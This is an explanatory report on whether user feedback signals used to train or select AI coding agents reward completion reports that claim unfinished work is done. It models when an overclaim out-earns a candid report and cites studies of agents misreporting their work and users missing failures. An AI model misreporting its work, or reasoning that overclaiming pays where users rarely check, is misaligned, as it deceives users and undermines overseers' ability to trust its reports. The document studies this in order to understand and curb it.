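# Product signals as rewards for coding assistants and agents: do they pay for work that only looks finished?

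## What product signals are and how they shape a model

A product signal is a record of what users do with a deployed tool's output or say about it. Companies that sell AI tools to programmers constantly record whether someone accepts a suggested line, deletes it a minute later, presses a thumbs-down button, closes the window, or comes back another day. Most of these signals are implicit, meaning the user did not intend them as a rating.

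Some companies turn the records into a number and train the model to raise it. Some use them to decide which version of a product to ship, and a company can do both. Both uses affect how the tool later behaves, including how it describes its work when it stops.

### Suggestion tools and agents

The older kind of tool suggests the next few lines of code. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot shows dimmed text at the cursor while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it, accepts part of it or keeps typing. Each suggestion is small, and the programmer is looking directly at it when judging it. The suggestion may be right or wrong, but it comes with no message claiming that the work is finished.

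An agent takes on a whole task described in ordinary language. It reads files, edits them, and runs commands such as the project's tests. After minutes or hours, it sends a completion report, in which it tells the user what it did and whether the task is finished. By then it may have changed dozens of files. The user can read the report before the code, or instead of it, so the report itself can affect what the user does next.

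The two kinds of tool also produce different usage data. GitHub, which sells Copilot, counts lines that users add themselves (by accepting a completion, or by inserting or copying code from a chat) separately from lines that agents add or delete for them. It also leaves agent edits out of its count of suggested lines. That makes sense, because agents often edit code without proposing the change first. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that edits still awaiting the user's review are already saved to disk, and that a test run will use them.

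### The signals, in the order they arise

The first event is display, when the tool shows the user something. For a suggestion tool, the number of displays is the denominator of the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is when the user is shown the list of changed files and the completion report.

Developers accept a suggestion with a single keystroke, but whether they do depends on more than the suggestion itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed industrial data and found that accepted suggestions were associated with developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. What counts as acceptance is also partly arbitrary for code in a chat window. GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance, but not the same copy made with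 Ctrl+C.

Acceptance is even harder to interpret when an agent makes the edits. In sessions where VS Code tracks pending edits, the user can press Keep or Undo, but staging a change (marking it for the next commit, the saved snapshot of the project) also keeps it automatically. An older mode, which VS Code plans to remove in February 2027, can keep edits after a set delay without a click. Changes the agent makes through terminal commands never appear among the pending edits. Anthropic addresses part of this problem in the usage records of its coding agent, Claude Code, which show whether the decision to accept or reject each edit came from the user, a configuration setting or an automated script. A reward that ignores this field would count edits accepted by a setting as user approval.

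After accepting code, people rewrite it, delete it, or ask the agent to redo it. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor, a company whose code editor includes both assistants and agents, measures this. Its keep rate is the share of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the codebase after a fixed time.

The user's reply carries the most information of any signal and is the hardest to turn into a number. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats every reply as containing an evaluation of the previous round and uses a language model to extract it. The model also records whether the user's verdict was fair, since users sometimes reject an answer that followed their instructions correctly. Heule and Katz also use a language model to read replies. They take moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success,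 and pasting in a stack trace (the listing a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

Ratings are the only signal in this list that users give deliberately, and they rarely give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A reward based only on those ratings would reflect a small set of turns that the developers themselves chose to rate.

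The session then ends, often with a silent ending, where the user leaves without replying to the agent's last message. Roughly a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied had only one user turn, so those users did not say in the conversation what they thought of the answer. Some had presumably got what they needed and others may have given up, but a silent ending looks the same in both cases.

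The slowest signal is whether the user returns the following week or keeps paying. GitHub reports weekly active users, the number of people who used Copilot within seven days. Whether someone returns reflects everything the tool did for them, so tracing it to one completion report is nearly impossible. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, which they call low, between the tone of users' messages in one four-week period and their return in the next.

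The builder has to choose a reward window, which is the period after an output during which user behaviour still counts towards its reward. A short window lets training proceed quickly, but it closes before some users have run the code. A longer window reveals more failures, but it slows training and allows more things besides the output to affect user behaviour.

### Training: the signal changes the weights

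Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on such signals. It adjusts the model to increase a number called the reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number. An invented example is a rule that gives one point for an edit the user keeps and minus one for an edit the user undoes. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. Lambert uses "policy" in the same way in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

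OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The update changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, so it affects everyone who uses the updated model, including users who produced none of the data.

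An agent may receive a single reward for a long stretch of work, including the files it read, its edits, the commands it ran and its final report. That reward isn't divided into a share for good code and a share for an accurate report. Suppose that in some recurring situation an agent words its last message in style A 70% of the time and in style B 30% of the time, and that sessions with style B bring in slightly more reward. The training update makes B a little more likely, even if nobody asked for B or noticed it. The next version might use B 32% of the time, and the one after that 35%.

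This process needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated. Each update slightly changes the model's habits, so data from the old version becomes a worse guide to the next update. A company that trains on live users therefore has to repeatedly release a new version, collect reactions to it and update it. Cursor does this with both Tab (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*) and Composer (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

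Reward hacking is raising the reward in a way its designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because this improves its score on a complexity measure. The term doesn't imply that the model has a plan or motive. If a certain kind of output scores well and the model sometimes produces it, training will make it more common. A false claim of success would count as reward hacking if it raised the reward. Whether it does depends on the signal and has to be tested.

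### Selection: people choose the version with better numbers

Product signals can also change what users get without changing a model's weights. In selection, a company compares finished models, prompts or tool versions and keeps the one with the best results. Companies usually do this with an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares the results. Cursor runs such tests on its harness, the software that supplies a model's prompt, tools and context and runs its actions. Heule and Katz report that in one test, using a more expensive model to summarise the context made a negligible difference to the agent's quality, and Cursor dropped the idea.

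Selection is blunter than training because it can only choose among versions that people have already built. A company that never tries a more upbeat prompt cannot select one, whereas training tries out wordings that nobody wrote down, at every update. But selection can still reward a fault unnoticed. If version B happens to produce more cheerful completion reports and the chosen metric rises with cheerfulness, B wins, and the people who approve it may believe they have picked the version that programs better.

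The same signal can influence both how a model is trained and whether it is released. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the training reward. Thumbs ratings are also among the figures it consults in A/B tests before a launch, and the tests of this update looked favourable. OpenAI released the update but began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably eager to please. OpenAI thinks the ratings were only one of several changes that contributed. Still, a test that uses the same kind of signal as the training is poorly suited to catching that signal's errors.

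A company may also collect a signal without training on it. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a short survey in Claude Code about how the session is going, calls it a satisfaction metric, and rules out using the answers to train models. That rule covers only training, so the metric could still influence a choice between two versions.

### One unfinished job, two reports

An invented case makes the problem concrete. A user asks an agent to move 40 files from an old software library, a package of ready-made code that other programs call on, to a new one. The agent converts 34 files and leaves 6 as they were. It runs the project's tests, and two of them fail. Then it writes its completion report, which could be this one:

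> I moved 34 of the 40 files to the new library; the other 6 still use the old one. Two tests fail, and I have not yet found the cause.

That is a candid partial report, because it sets out what is unfinished and what is failing. Or the agent could write this:

> The move to the new library is complete. All 40 files now use it, and all tests pass.

That is an overclaim, a claim that credits the agent with more than it achieved. The code on the user's disk is identical in both cases, but the message leads the user to believe different things about it. After the overclaim, the user has apparent success, meaning output they take for finished work when the signal is recorded, until a test run or a colleague shows otherwise.

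Which of the two reports gets the higher reward may depend on whether the signal is an accepted edit, a thumbs-up, a silent ending or a renewed subscription. It can also depend on the reward window and on how carefully the user checks.

The cleanest way to test whether product signals reward work that only looks finished would be to give users the same half-finished project, randomly assign each a report that either claims success or admits what is missing, and compare the signals that follow. Using existing logs is cheaper, but simply comparing the signals after each kind of report will mislead, because candid reports of partial work come only from unfinished projects, while claims of success also come from finished ones.

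A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 100 sessions, 80 end with the job done and the agent truthfully reporting success, for an average reward of 0.9. Another 10 end with a candid report of partial work and average 0.4, and the last 10 end with a false claim of success and average 0.3. Reports of success, true and false together, then average 0.83, about twice the average for candid partial reports, even though false claims averaged less than candid reports when the work was incomplete. To detect this, an analyst must know which jobs were really done, which requires a check independent of both the agent's report and the user's reaction.

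Training on live data is less prone to this mistake because the policy varies its wording partly by chance, so over many updates, training in effect compares different reports on work in the same state. But the model uses the same weights in every state. Rewarding true announcements that work is finished can therefore make such announcements more common in general. They may also become more common on jobs like the one with 6 files left over, especially if the model is poor at telling whether it has finished.

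## Finding out which signals a company uses, and for what

To learn which signals shape a coding tool, an outsider has to combine several kinds of documents. A company's data terms set out what it may do with users' data, while its engineering posts and technical reports describe what its staff did with some of that data.

### Reading the documents

The data terms come first because they determine whose behaviour can be used in training. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when the Privacy Mode setting is off, Cursor may use code, prompts and "editor actions" to improve its features and train its models. Editor actions presumably include accepting or undoing an edit, though Cursor doesn't say so. When Privacy Mode is on, Cursor promises not to train on "Customer Data", which the overview doesn't define. On a help page, Cursor promises only that it will never train on the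 user's code. An outsider can't tell from this wording whether a record that someone pressed Tab, with the code removed, could still be used to calculate a reward.

GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on the inputs and outputs of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. It excludes the contents of private repositories (a project's stored code and its history) "at rest", but may still train on code from those repositories that Copilot processes while the user is working. The exclusion probably also limits which signals GitHub can train on. To learn whether a suggestion was still in a private project a month later, GitHub would have to look at stored code or wait until the user opened that file with Copilot again.

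The next place to look is engineering posts, where companies tend to describe their rewards. From Cursor's data terms alone, a reader could conclude only that the company may train on editor actions. Jain's post on Tab and Jackson and colleagues' post on Composer show that Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards for both models.

Technical reports and system cards (documents developers publish with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests) are worth searching for words such as "reward", "feedback" and "production". A method described in a paper may not be used in a released product, so that link needs separate evidence. For example, the study of developers inside Google analysed thumbs ratings for research, which doesn't show that Google trains on them. Accounts of failures can be more specific. OpenAI described how thumbs ratings had entered a training reward when it explained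 what went wrong with its GPT-4o update.

Occasionally someone can find out which signals a product uses by taking its software apart. Jain recounts that a programmer, Parth Thakkar, did this with GitHub Copilot in 2022 and found a small statistical model that scored each moment when Copilot might make a suggestion. The model used 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the model predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion, but what GitHub trained it to predict is unknown.

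### Sorting each use

The next step is to sort each stated use into training, selection or monitoring. In monitoring, the company watches the released product for faults. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when the rate of unexplained errors in any of the agent's tools passes a fixed threshold. Errors they expect now and then, such as an attempt to read a missing file, trigger an alert when their rate rises well above normal for that tool and model. One of the error categories covers actions that the user aborted, so this monitoring also includes a product signal.

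A signal used for monitoring can also influence training. While monitoring Composer, Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward in response. The edit rate was a monitoring signal that affected the model only through their decision to change the reward.

Many data terms use the word "improve", which covers all of these uses. It is safest to record such a statement as permission and leave the use open until another document narrows it down.

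### Permission to train is not a reward

Under GitHub's 2026 change, the data it may collect for training includes outputs that users accepted or modified, and their thumbs ratings. This permission leaves open how the data is used, and GitHub does not say that Copilot is now rewarded for every acceptance. Accepted outputs can enter training in several ways, and each would affect completion reports differently.

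The permission is compatible with three ways of training on what users accepted. GitHub could train a model to imitate only the accepted code. The agent's closing messages would then be absent from the training examples, although they might have influenced which code users accepted. GitHub could also train the model on whole sessions that ended in acceptance, in which case it would learn to imitate the closing messages too, including any overclaims that users had believed. Or GitHub could use acceptance as a reward, which would make overclaims more common where they raised acceptance and less common where they lowered it.

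GitHub documents one other use of acceptance, as a measure of whether training worked. It reports that models trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees had higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. A company that judges its training methods by acceptance will tend to keep the methods that raise it, even if it never uses individual acceptances as rewards.

The same caution applies to Jackson and colleagues, who report how often agent edits persisted and how often users sent dissatisfied follow-ups in an A/B test of Composer. Both measures could plausibly be part of the reward, since the post describes a reward built from user responses. But the authors present them as test results and don't list the responses that counted in training.

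### What the documents support

A blank cell in the table means that the entry still needs a first-hand document, though the company may have disclosed the information. Documents from Google, Cognition (the company behind the Windsurf editor) and JetBrains (which also makes code editors) have not yet been checked.

| Company and product | Signal | Stated use | Date | Opt-out | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
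| Cursor, Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Training, as a reward (Jain) | September 2025 | Privacy Mode | The full reward formula |
| Cursor, Composer | User responses to the agent | Training, as a reward (Jackson and colleagues) | March 2026 | Privacy Mode | Which responses count, and how much |
| Cursor, Composer | Persisting edits; dissatisfied follow-ups | Selection, as A/B test results (Jackson and colleagues) | March 2026 | | Whether the same figures enter the reward |
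| Cursor, agent harness | Keep rate; replies read by a language model | Selection (Heule and Katz) | | | How long code must survive |
| Cursor, agent harness | Tool errors, including user aborts | Monitoring (Heule and Katz) | | | The alert thresholds |
| GitHub Copilot | Accepted or modified outputs; thumbs ratings | Training, method unspecified (GitHub) | From April 2026 | A setting on Free, Pro and Pro+; Business and Enterprise excluded | Whether acceptance or ratings are rewards |
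| OpenAI, GPT-4o (a general chat model) | Thumbs ratings | Training, as a reward; selection | April 2025 | | |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Answers to a session survey | Satisfaction metric, excluded from training | | | |
| Google | | | | | |
| Cognition, Windsurf | | | | | |
| JetBrains | | | | | |

Anthropic's opt-out cell is blank because there is no first-hand source for it. According to an item listed beside *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy* on FeedBagel, a news aggregator, Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions unless users opt out. This seems to refer to a 2025 change in its consumer terms. The item is a reason to look up those terms, but it can't establish which plans they cover or how the data enters training. If the item is accurate, Anthropic trains on some coding sessions but not on the survey answers about them, which would be another reason to record each signal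 separately.

### Cursor after the sale

Documents can also go out of date quickly. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Cursor's main wording on training stayed the same after the purchase. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, has a copy of Cursor's data overview dated 3 September that still bars training on Customer Data when Privacy Mode is on and permits it when the setting is off. ConductAtlas (2026) last captured the page on 21 October, almost six weeks before the name changed, so anyone judging Grok Build should start from its current terms.

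Cursor changed other parts of the overview, according to ConductAtlas. In July, it added SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, to the model providers whose retention rules users should consult. It also deleted a statement that it might share prompts with the provider of the user's chosen model. In late August, it removed an assurance that the readable code it uploads to index a project ceases to exist after each request (ConductAtlas, *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, 2026). ConductAtlas also noted that in October Cursor removed an explicit statement from its separate privacy policy that it does not "sell" or "share" personal data. These deletions leave users with fewer written assurances, but none adds a permission to train.

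Even so, the existing permission may now cover more models than before. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may use editor actions to train "our models". When Cursor announced the sale, it presented Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two companies could build together. The overview doesn't make clear whether "our models" now includes Grok. If it does, a user's edits could help train models well beyond Tab and Composer.

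In the forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked whether Privacy Mode covered Grok Bot, an AI agent available through Cursor accounts. The reply was that it did, and that neither Cursor nor xAI would train on that data. A forum reply is weaker evidence than the terms themselves, particularly if the terms later change.

A company may also release a feature before publishing its data terms. In *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Cursor had turned on Origin, which hosts customers' code, by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. A company that hosts code is well placed to see whether an agent's edits survive for months, so the missing terms matter for working out how long Cursor's reward windows could become.

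A company's practice can also depart from its terms. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a security researcher's finding that an earlier SpaceXAI coding tool, also called Grok Build, had been uploading much more of customers' repositories than its tasks required. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* concerns a possible problem that Cursor engineers found in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced Grok Bot in August. The investigation is a reason to ask how a company enforces its exclusions, though it doesn't prove that SpaceX trained on the data.

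### Whose behaviour can train the model

Opt-outs and business contracts remove particular kinds of users from the training data, so those who remain are unlikely to be typical. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), GitHub previously said it did not train on data from any Copilot plan. It then began training on data from Microsoft's employees, and since April 2026 it has been able to include individuals on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who have not opted out. Business and Enterprise customers are excluded. Students and teachers who get Pro free are also excluded, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026).

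Employers and universities can exclude more professional work from the sample. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) requires people working on university-owned code to use the university's Business or Enterprise licences. They may use a personal plan only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

Cursor similarly turns Privacy Mode on by default for every member of a team, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off. According to a user's quote from Cursor's security page in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, more than half of all users had Privacy Mode on. If Cursor keeps all of these users' reactions out of training, its rewards come from a minority of its users that includes few teams.

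Customers' choice of model narrows the sample again. Composer's on-policy data must come from sessions where Composer did the work, so a customer who always picks an OpenAI model contributes none. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reported in December that the two companies had agreed to keep OpenAI's models in the editor, so such customers will remain.

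Selecting conversations by rating can also distort the sample. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, stores a conversation only if the user rates it, because it treats the rating as consent. This protects privacy, but if Zed's users rate as rarely as the developers inside Google did, its sample will lack nearly all the conversations that ended silently.

For completion reports, the most important fact about the remaining users is whether they check the work. The noticing rate is the share of undisclosed failures that users discover within the reward window. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overclaim gets a reward of 1 if the user misses the failure and 0 if the user notices it, while a candid partial report always gets 0.5. If the noticing rate is 30% among individuals whose data the company can use and 80% among business users, overclaims average 0.7 with individuals and 0.2 with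 business users. If the two groups are equally large, overclaims average 0.45 across all users, which is less than the candid report gets. But the company trains only on the individuals' data, in which overclaims get the higher average reward.

Individuals could instead be more likely than business teams to notice unfinished work before the reward window closes. Business teams often have colleagues and automated tests to check code, but those checks may come too late to affect the reward. Some individuals may review every line because nobody else will. None of the companies' documents discussed here reports how often either group notices such work.

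Giving some sessions extra weight can correct for an underrepresented group, but not for one with no sessions in the data. A/B tests might reach some of the missing users, since Cursor's promise about Privacy Mode concerns training and does not by itself exclude anyone from a test. A company that includes them can compare their reactions with those of the users whose sessions it trains on, and see whether a new version does worse with the users left out of training.

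## When an overclaim earns more than a candid report

The users who remain in the training data may push a model towards overclaiming. Whether they do depends on how often they notice unfinished work, how they react when they notice it, and how they treat an agent that admits the work is unfinished.

### The comparison

Suppose an agent has stopped with the job incomplete, as in the library move where 6 of the 40 files still used the old library. Agents often stop short like this and misreport it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. These figures don't show whether product signals contributed.

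Let a positive signal, such as a thumbs-up or a kept edit, count as +1, and a negative one, such as a thumbs-down or an undone edit, as −1. If the agent writes a candid partial report, some users will be glad to have 34 converted files and a list of the rest, and others will be annoyed. Call the probability of a positive signal *a*. On average, the candid report earns

*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × (−1) = 2*a* − 1.

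If the agent overclaims instead, its reward depends on the noticing rate, *d*. Users who miss the failure give +1. When users discover it within the reward window, the agent loses *L*. If the reward treats a discovered overclaim like any other negative signal, *L* is 1. It is larger if the builder has set a heavier penalty, or if annoyed users produce several negative signals at once. On average, the overclaim earns

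(1 − *d*) − *dL* = 1 − *d*(1 + *L*).

The candid report therefore earns more when

*d* > (2 − 2*a*) / (1 + *L*).

The numerator is the difference between a guaranteed +1 and the candid report's reward. The denominator is how much the agent loses when a user discovers an overclaim, which is the missed +1 plus the penalty *L*.

With *a* = 0.4 and *L* = 1, for example, the candid report averages −0.2, and the overclaim averages more than that unless users notice at least 60% of failures. If they notice 30%, the overclaim averages 0.4. With *L* = 3, the threshold falls to 30%. The table, which also uses invented values, gives the noticing rate above which the candid report has the higher average.

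| Chance that candour gets a positive signal (*a*) | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When *L* is 1, overclaiming gets a higher reward than a candid report if users miss failures more often than they approve of candour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their simulated users cannot see that a booking tool has failed and tend to react badly when the assistant mentions it.

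Under some rewards, a candid report earns less than an overclaim even if users always notice the problem. Suppose a user who finds the 6 unconverted files fixes them without commenting, and the reward counts that as neutral, so *L* is 0, while users who dislike a candid report do complain, and each complaint counts as −1. With *a* = 0.4, the threshold is then 1.2, and no noticing rate can exceed 1. A reward could easily end up like this by accident, because a report that mentions a problem gives the user something to complain about straight away.

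Overclaims can also earn more than candid reports on some jobs even when the average noticing rate is above the threshold. Suppose half of an agent's unfinished jobs crash as soon as someone runs the code, and users notice 90% of these failures. The other half have less visible failures, such as a missing security check, and users notice 10%. The average is 50%, above the threshold of 0.3 for *a* = 0.4 and *L* = 3. But on the jobs with less visible failures, overclaims earn 0.6 on average and candid reports earn −0.2. If the model can tell the two kinds of job apart, training can make it candid about the failures users would have found anyway and misleading about the rest.

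### What the calculation leaves out

The agent might instead be able to finish the job. Suppose finished work earns +1, minus *c* for the extra time it takes, because users get impatient or the reward penalises long sessions. Finishing then earns more than overclaiming only if *c* is less than *d*(1 + *L*). With *d* = 0.1 and *L* = 1, overclaiming earns more whenever *c* is above 0.2. A low noticing rate therefore weakens the incentive to do the work as well as the incentive to report it accurately.

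A candid report can also lead to finished work. A user who reads that 6 files remain may tell the agent to carry on, and be satisfied ten minutes later. This raises *a* if the reward covers the whole session, but if it covers only the user's next message, the agent may get little credit for the report.

Another assumption is that the agent knows the job is incomplete. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten command-line agents. They almost always tried to check their solutions, but their checks missed nearly four in ten of the incorrect ones. Agents therefore sometimes overclaim without having seen any evidence that their work was wrong. Even then, they could say what they had not checked.

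Caution is harder to reward when the agent is unsure whether it has finished. Let *q* be the probability that the job is finished, given what the agent has seen. Users can discover a failure only if there is one, so an unqualified claim of success now earns 1 − (1 − *q*)*d*(1 + *L*). If a cautious report still gets a positive signal with probability *a*, the value of *d* above which caution earns more is the old threshold divided by 1 − *q*. With *a* = 0.4, *L* = 3 and an even chance that the job is finished, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.3. The real increase is probably smaller, because users who find that the work was finished may forgive the caution.

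Users also change their habits. Someone who has caught an agent overclaiming may check everything it does from then on, or stop using it. A reward based on one session does not include the company's loss from this, and even a longer reward window would capture only part of it. If an agent gets most jobs right, its users may reasonably check less, which makes them more likely to miss the failures that remain. Users could therefore notice a smaller share of a better model's failures than of a worse model's.

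Finally, some rewards score only the code. If the score comes from hidden tests, the two reports on the library move earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favour either. A reward based on kept edits can favour one over the other, because the report can influence which edits users keep.

### How closely users check

None of the following studies measures *d* directly. That would require a sample of undisclosed failures, including those nobody noticed, and a count of how many of them users discovered in time. The studies do show how much people review an AI tool's work and how well they judge it.

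Some users review AI-generated code very closely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When the developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

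People like these presumably notice a high share of failures, since they know their projects well and work to strict standards. But the acceptance figure doesn't show how many failures they caught, because they could have rejected working code over its style or accepted code with a fault they overlooked.

The same developers badly misjudged the tools' overall effect on their speed, though they were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The correlation between the developers' forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

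Some product signals record a developer's judgement of one edit, while others reflect a general impression of the tool. A developer could correctly undo every bad edit and still renew the subscription because they wrongly believe the tool saves time. But misjudging time is a different error from missing a failure, so we can't infer from the trial how often these developers would have believed a false completion report.

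The slowdown is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, partly because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

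It is unclear whether people still misjudge the tools as badly. In May, METR (2026) reported on a survey of 349 technical workers, who estimated that they worked a median of three times as fast with AI as without it. When asked about the value of their work, they gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Nobody timed these workers, so their answers can't be checked against measured speeds. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

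### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how ordinary users of Claude Code supervise it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

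Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In Anthropic's sample, which Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar interruption rate, 4.5% of turns, among open-source developers who had agreed to share their sessions. Those developers also pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, so they were hardly passive.

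But people interrupt an agent before it has written its completion report. A user who interrupts readily may also check the final claims carefully, or may rely on them more, having watched fewer of the steps. The comparison by experience is also weak because people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

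A click on an approval button is poor evidence that the user reviewed anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, which would explain a high approval rate, so Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

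This test resembles a measurement of *d* in that the researchers planted the failures, so they knew how many the testers missed. But Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most such requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. They also had to judge a command in the middle of a task, as one request among dozens, whereas a completion report usually comes once, at the end.

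People look harder at some things an agent shows them than at others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Like a plan, a completion report describes a whole piece of work. But users have to decide on a plan before anything happens, whereas they can read "all tests pass" in a report and move on.

Auto-approval has also become harder to interpret since Anthropic's February study. Users then had to choose to let the agent run without manual approval. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, so a session without manual approvals no longer shows that the user decided to trust the agent.

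### Review by colleagues

In a company, colleagues may catch what the agent's user misses, usually when they review a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set staff the goal of doubling their output with AI.

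Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on around three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Automated review replaced much of the missing human review, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

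Despite this, the proportion of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if thinner review had let many more faults through. But someone has to discover a fault before reversing the change that caused it, so if people notice less because they review less, reversals can stay flat while faults accumulate. He et al. treat the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

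The decline in review was not specific to AI-written work either. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-created were no less likely than others to get a human review, and after the June 2025 announcement they drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises studies with similarly mixed results. In one, many AI-generated pull requests received no review, while in another, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. How often a company notices overclaims probably depends heavily on how its teams organise review and whether they review before the reward window closes.

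### Errors that people were looking for, and errors they reported

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports the studies closest to the question, three user studies in which people checked the finished work of an agent that operates a computer. Given a detailed list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with a large impact. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

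These participants were trying to verify the agent's work, which many users in a hurry will not do, so people could notice fewer failures in everyday use. But programmers who know their own code may spot things that a study participant would miss. The rise in confidence is a concern when ratings are used as a reward, because a clearer-looking completion report might bring in more positive signals without making users any better at finding failures.

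*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58%, or about 3,600, involved an agent misreporting its own work. Developers evidently catch many false reports, but the total excludes those that nobody noticed, because an episode counted only if the developer pushed back in the conversation.

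Episodes of all kinds became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved misreporting. Agents may have been misreporting a larger share of their failures, or developers may have become better at spotting it. A count of complaints can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither could a reward based on complaints.

Product signals also miss developers who notice a false report and quietly fix or discard the code, so the reward is the same as if they hadn't noticed. If only half of discoveries leave a negative signal and the rest look like success, the threshold doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example where *a* = 0.4 and *L* = 3.

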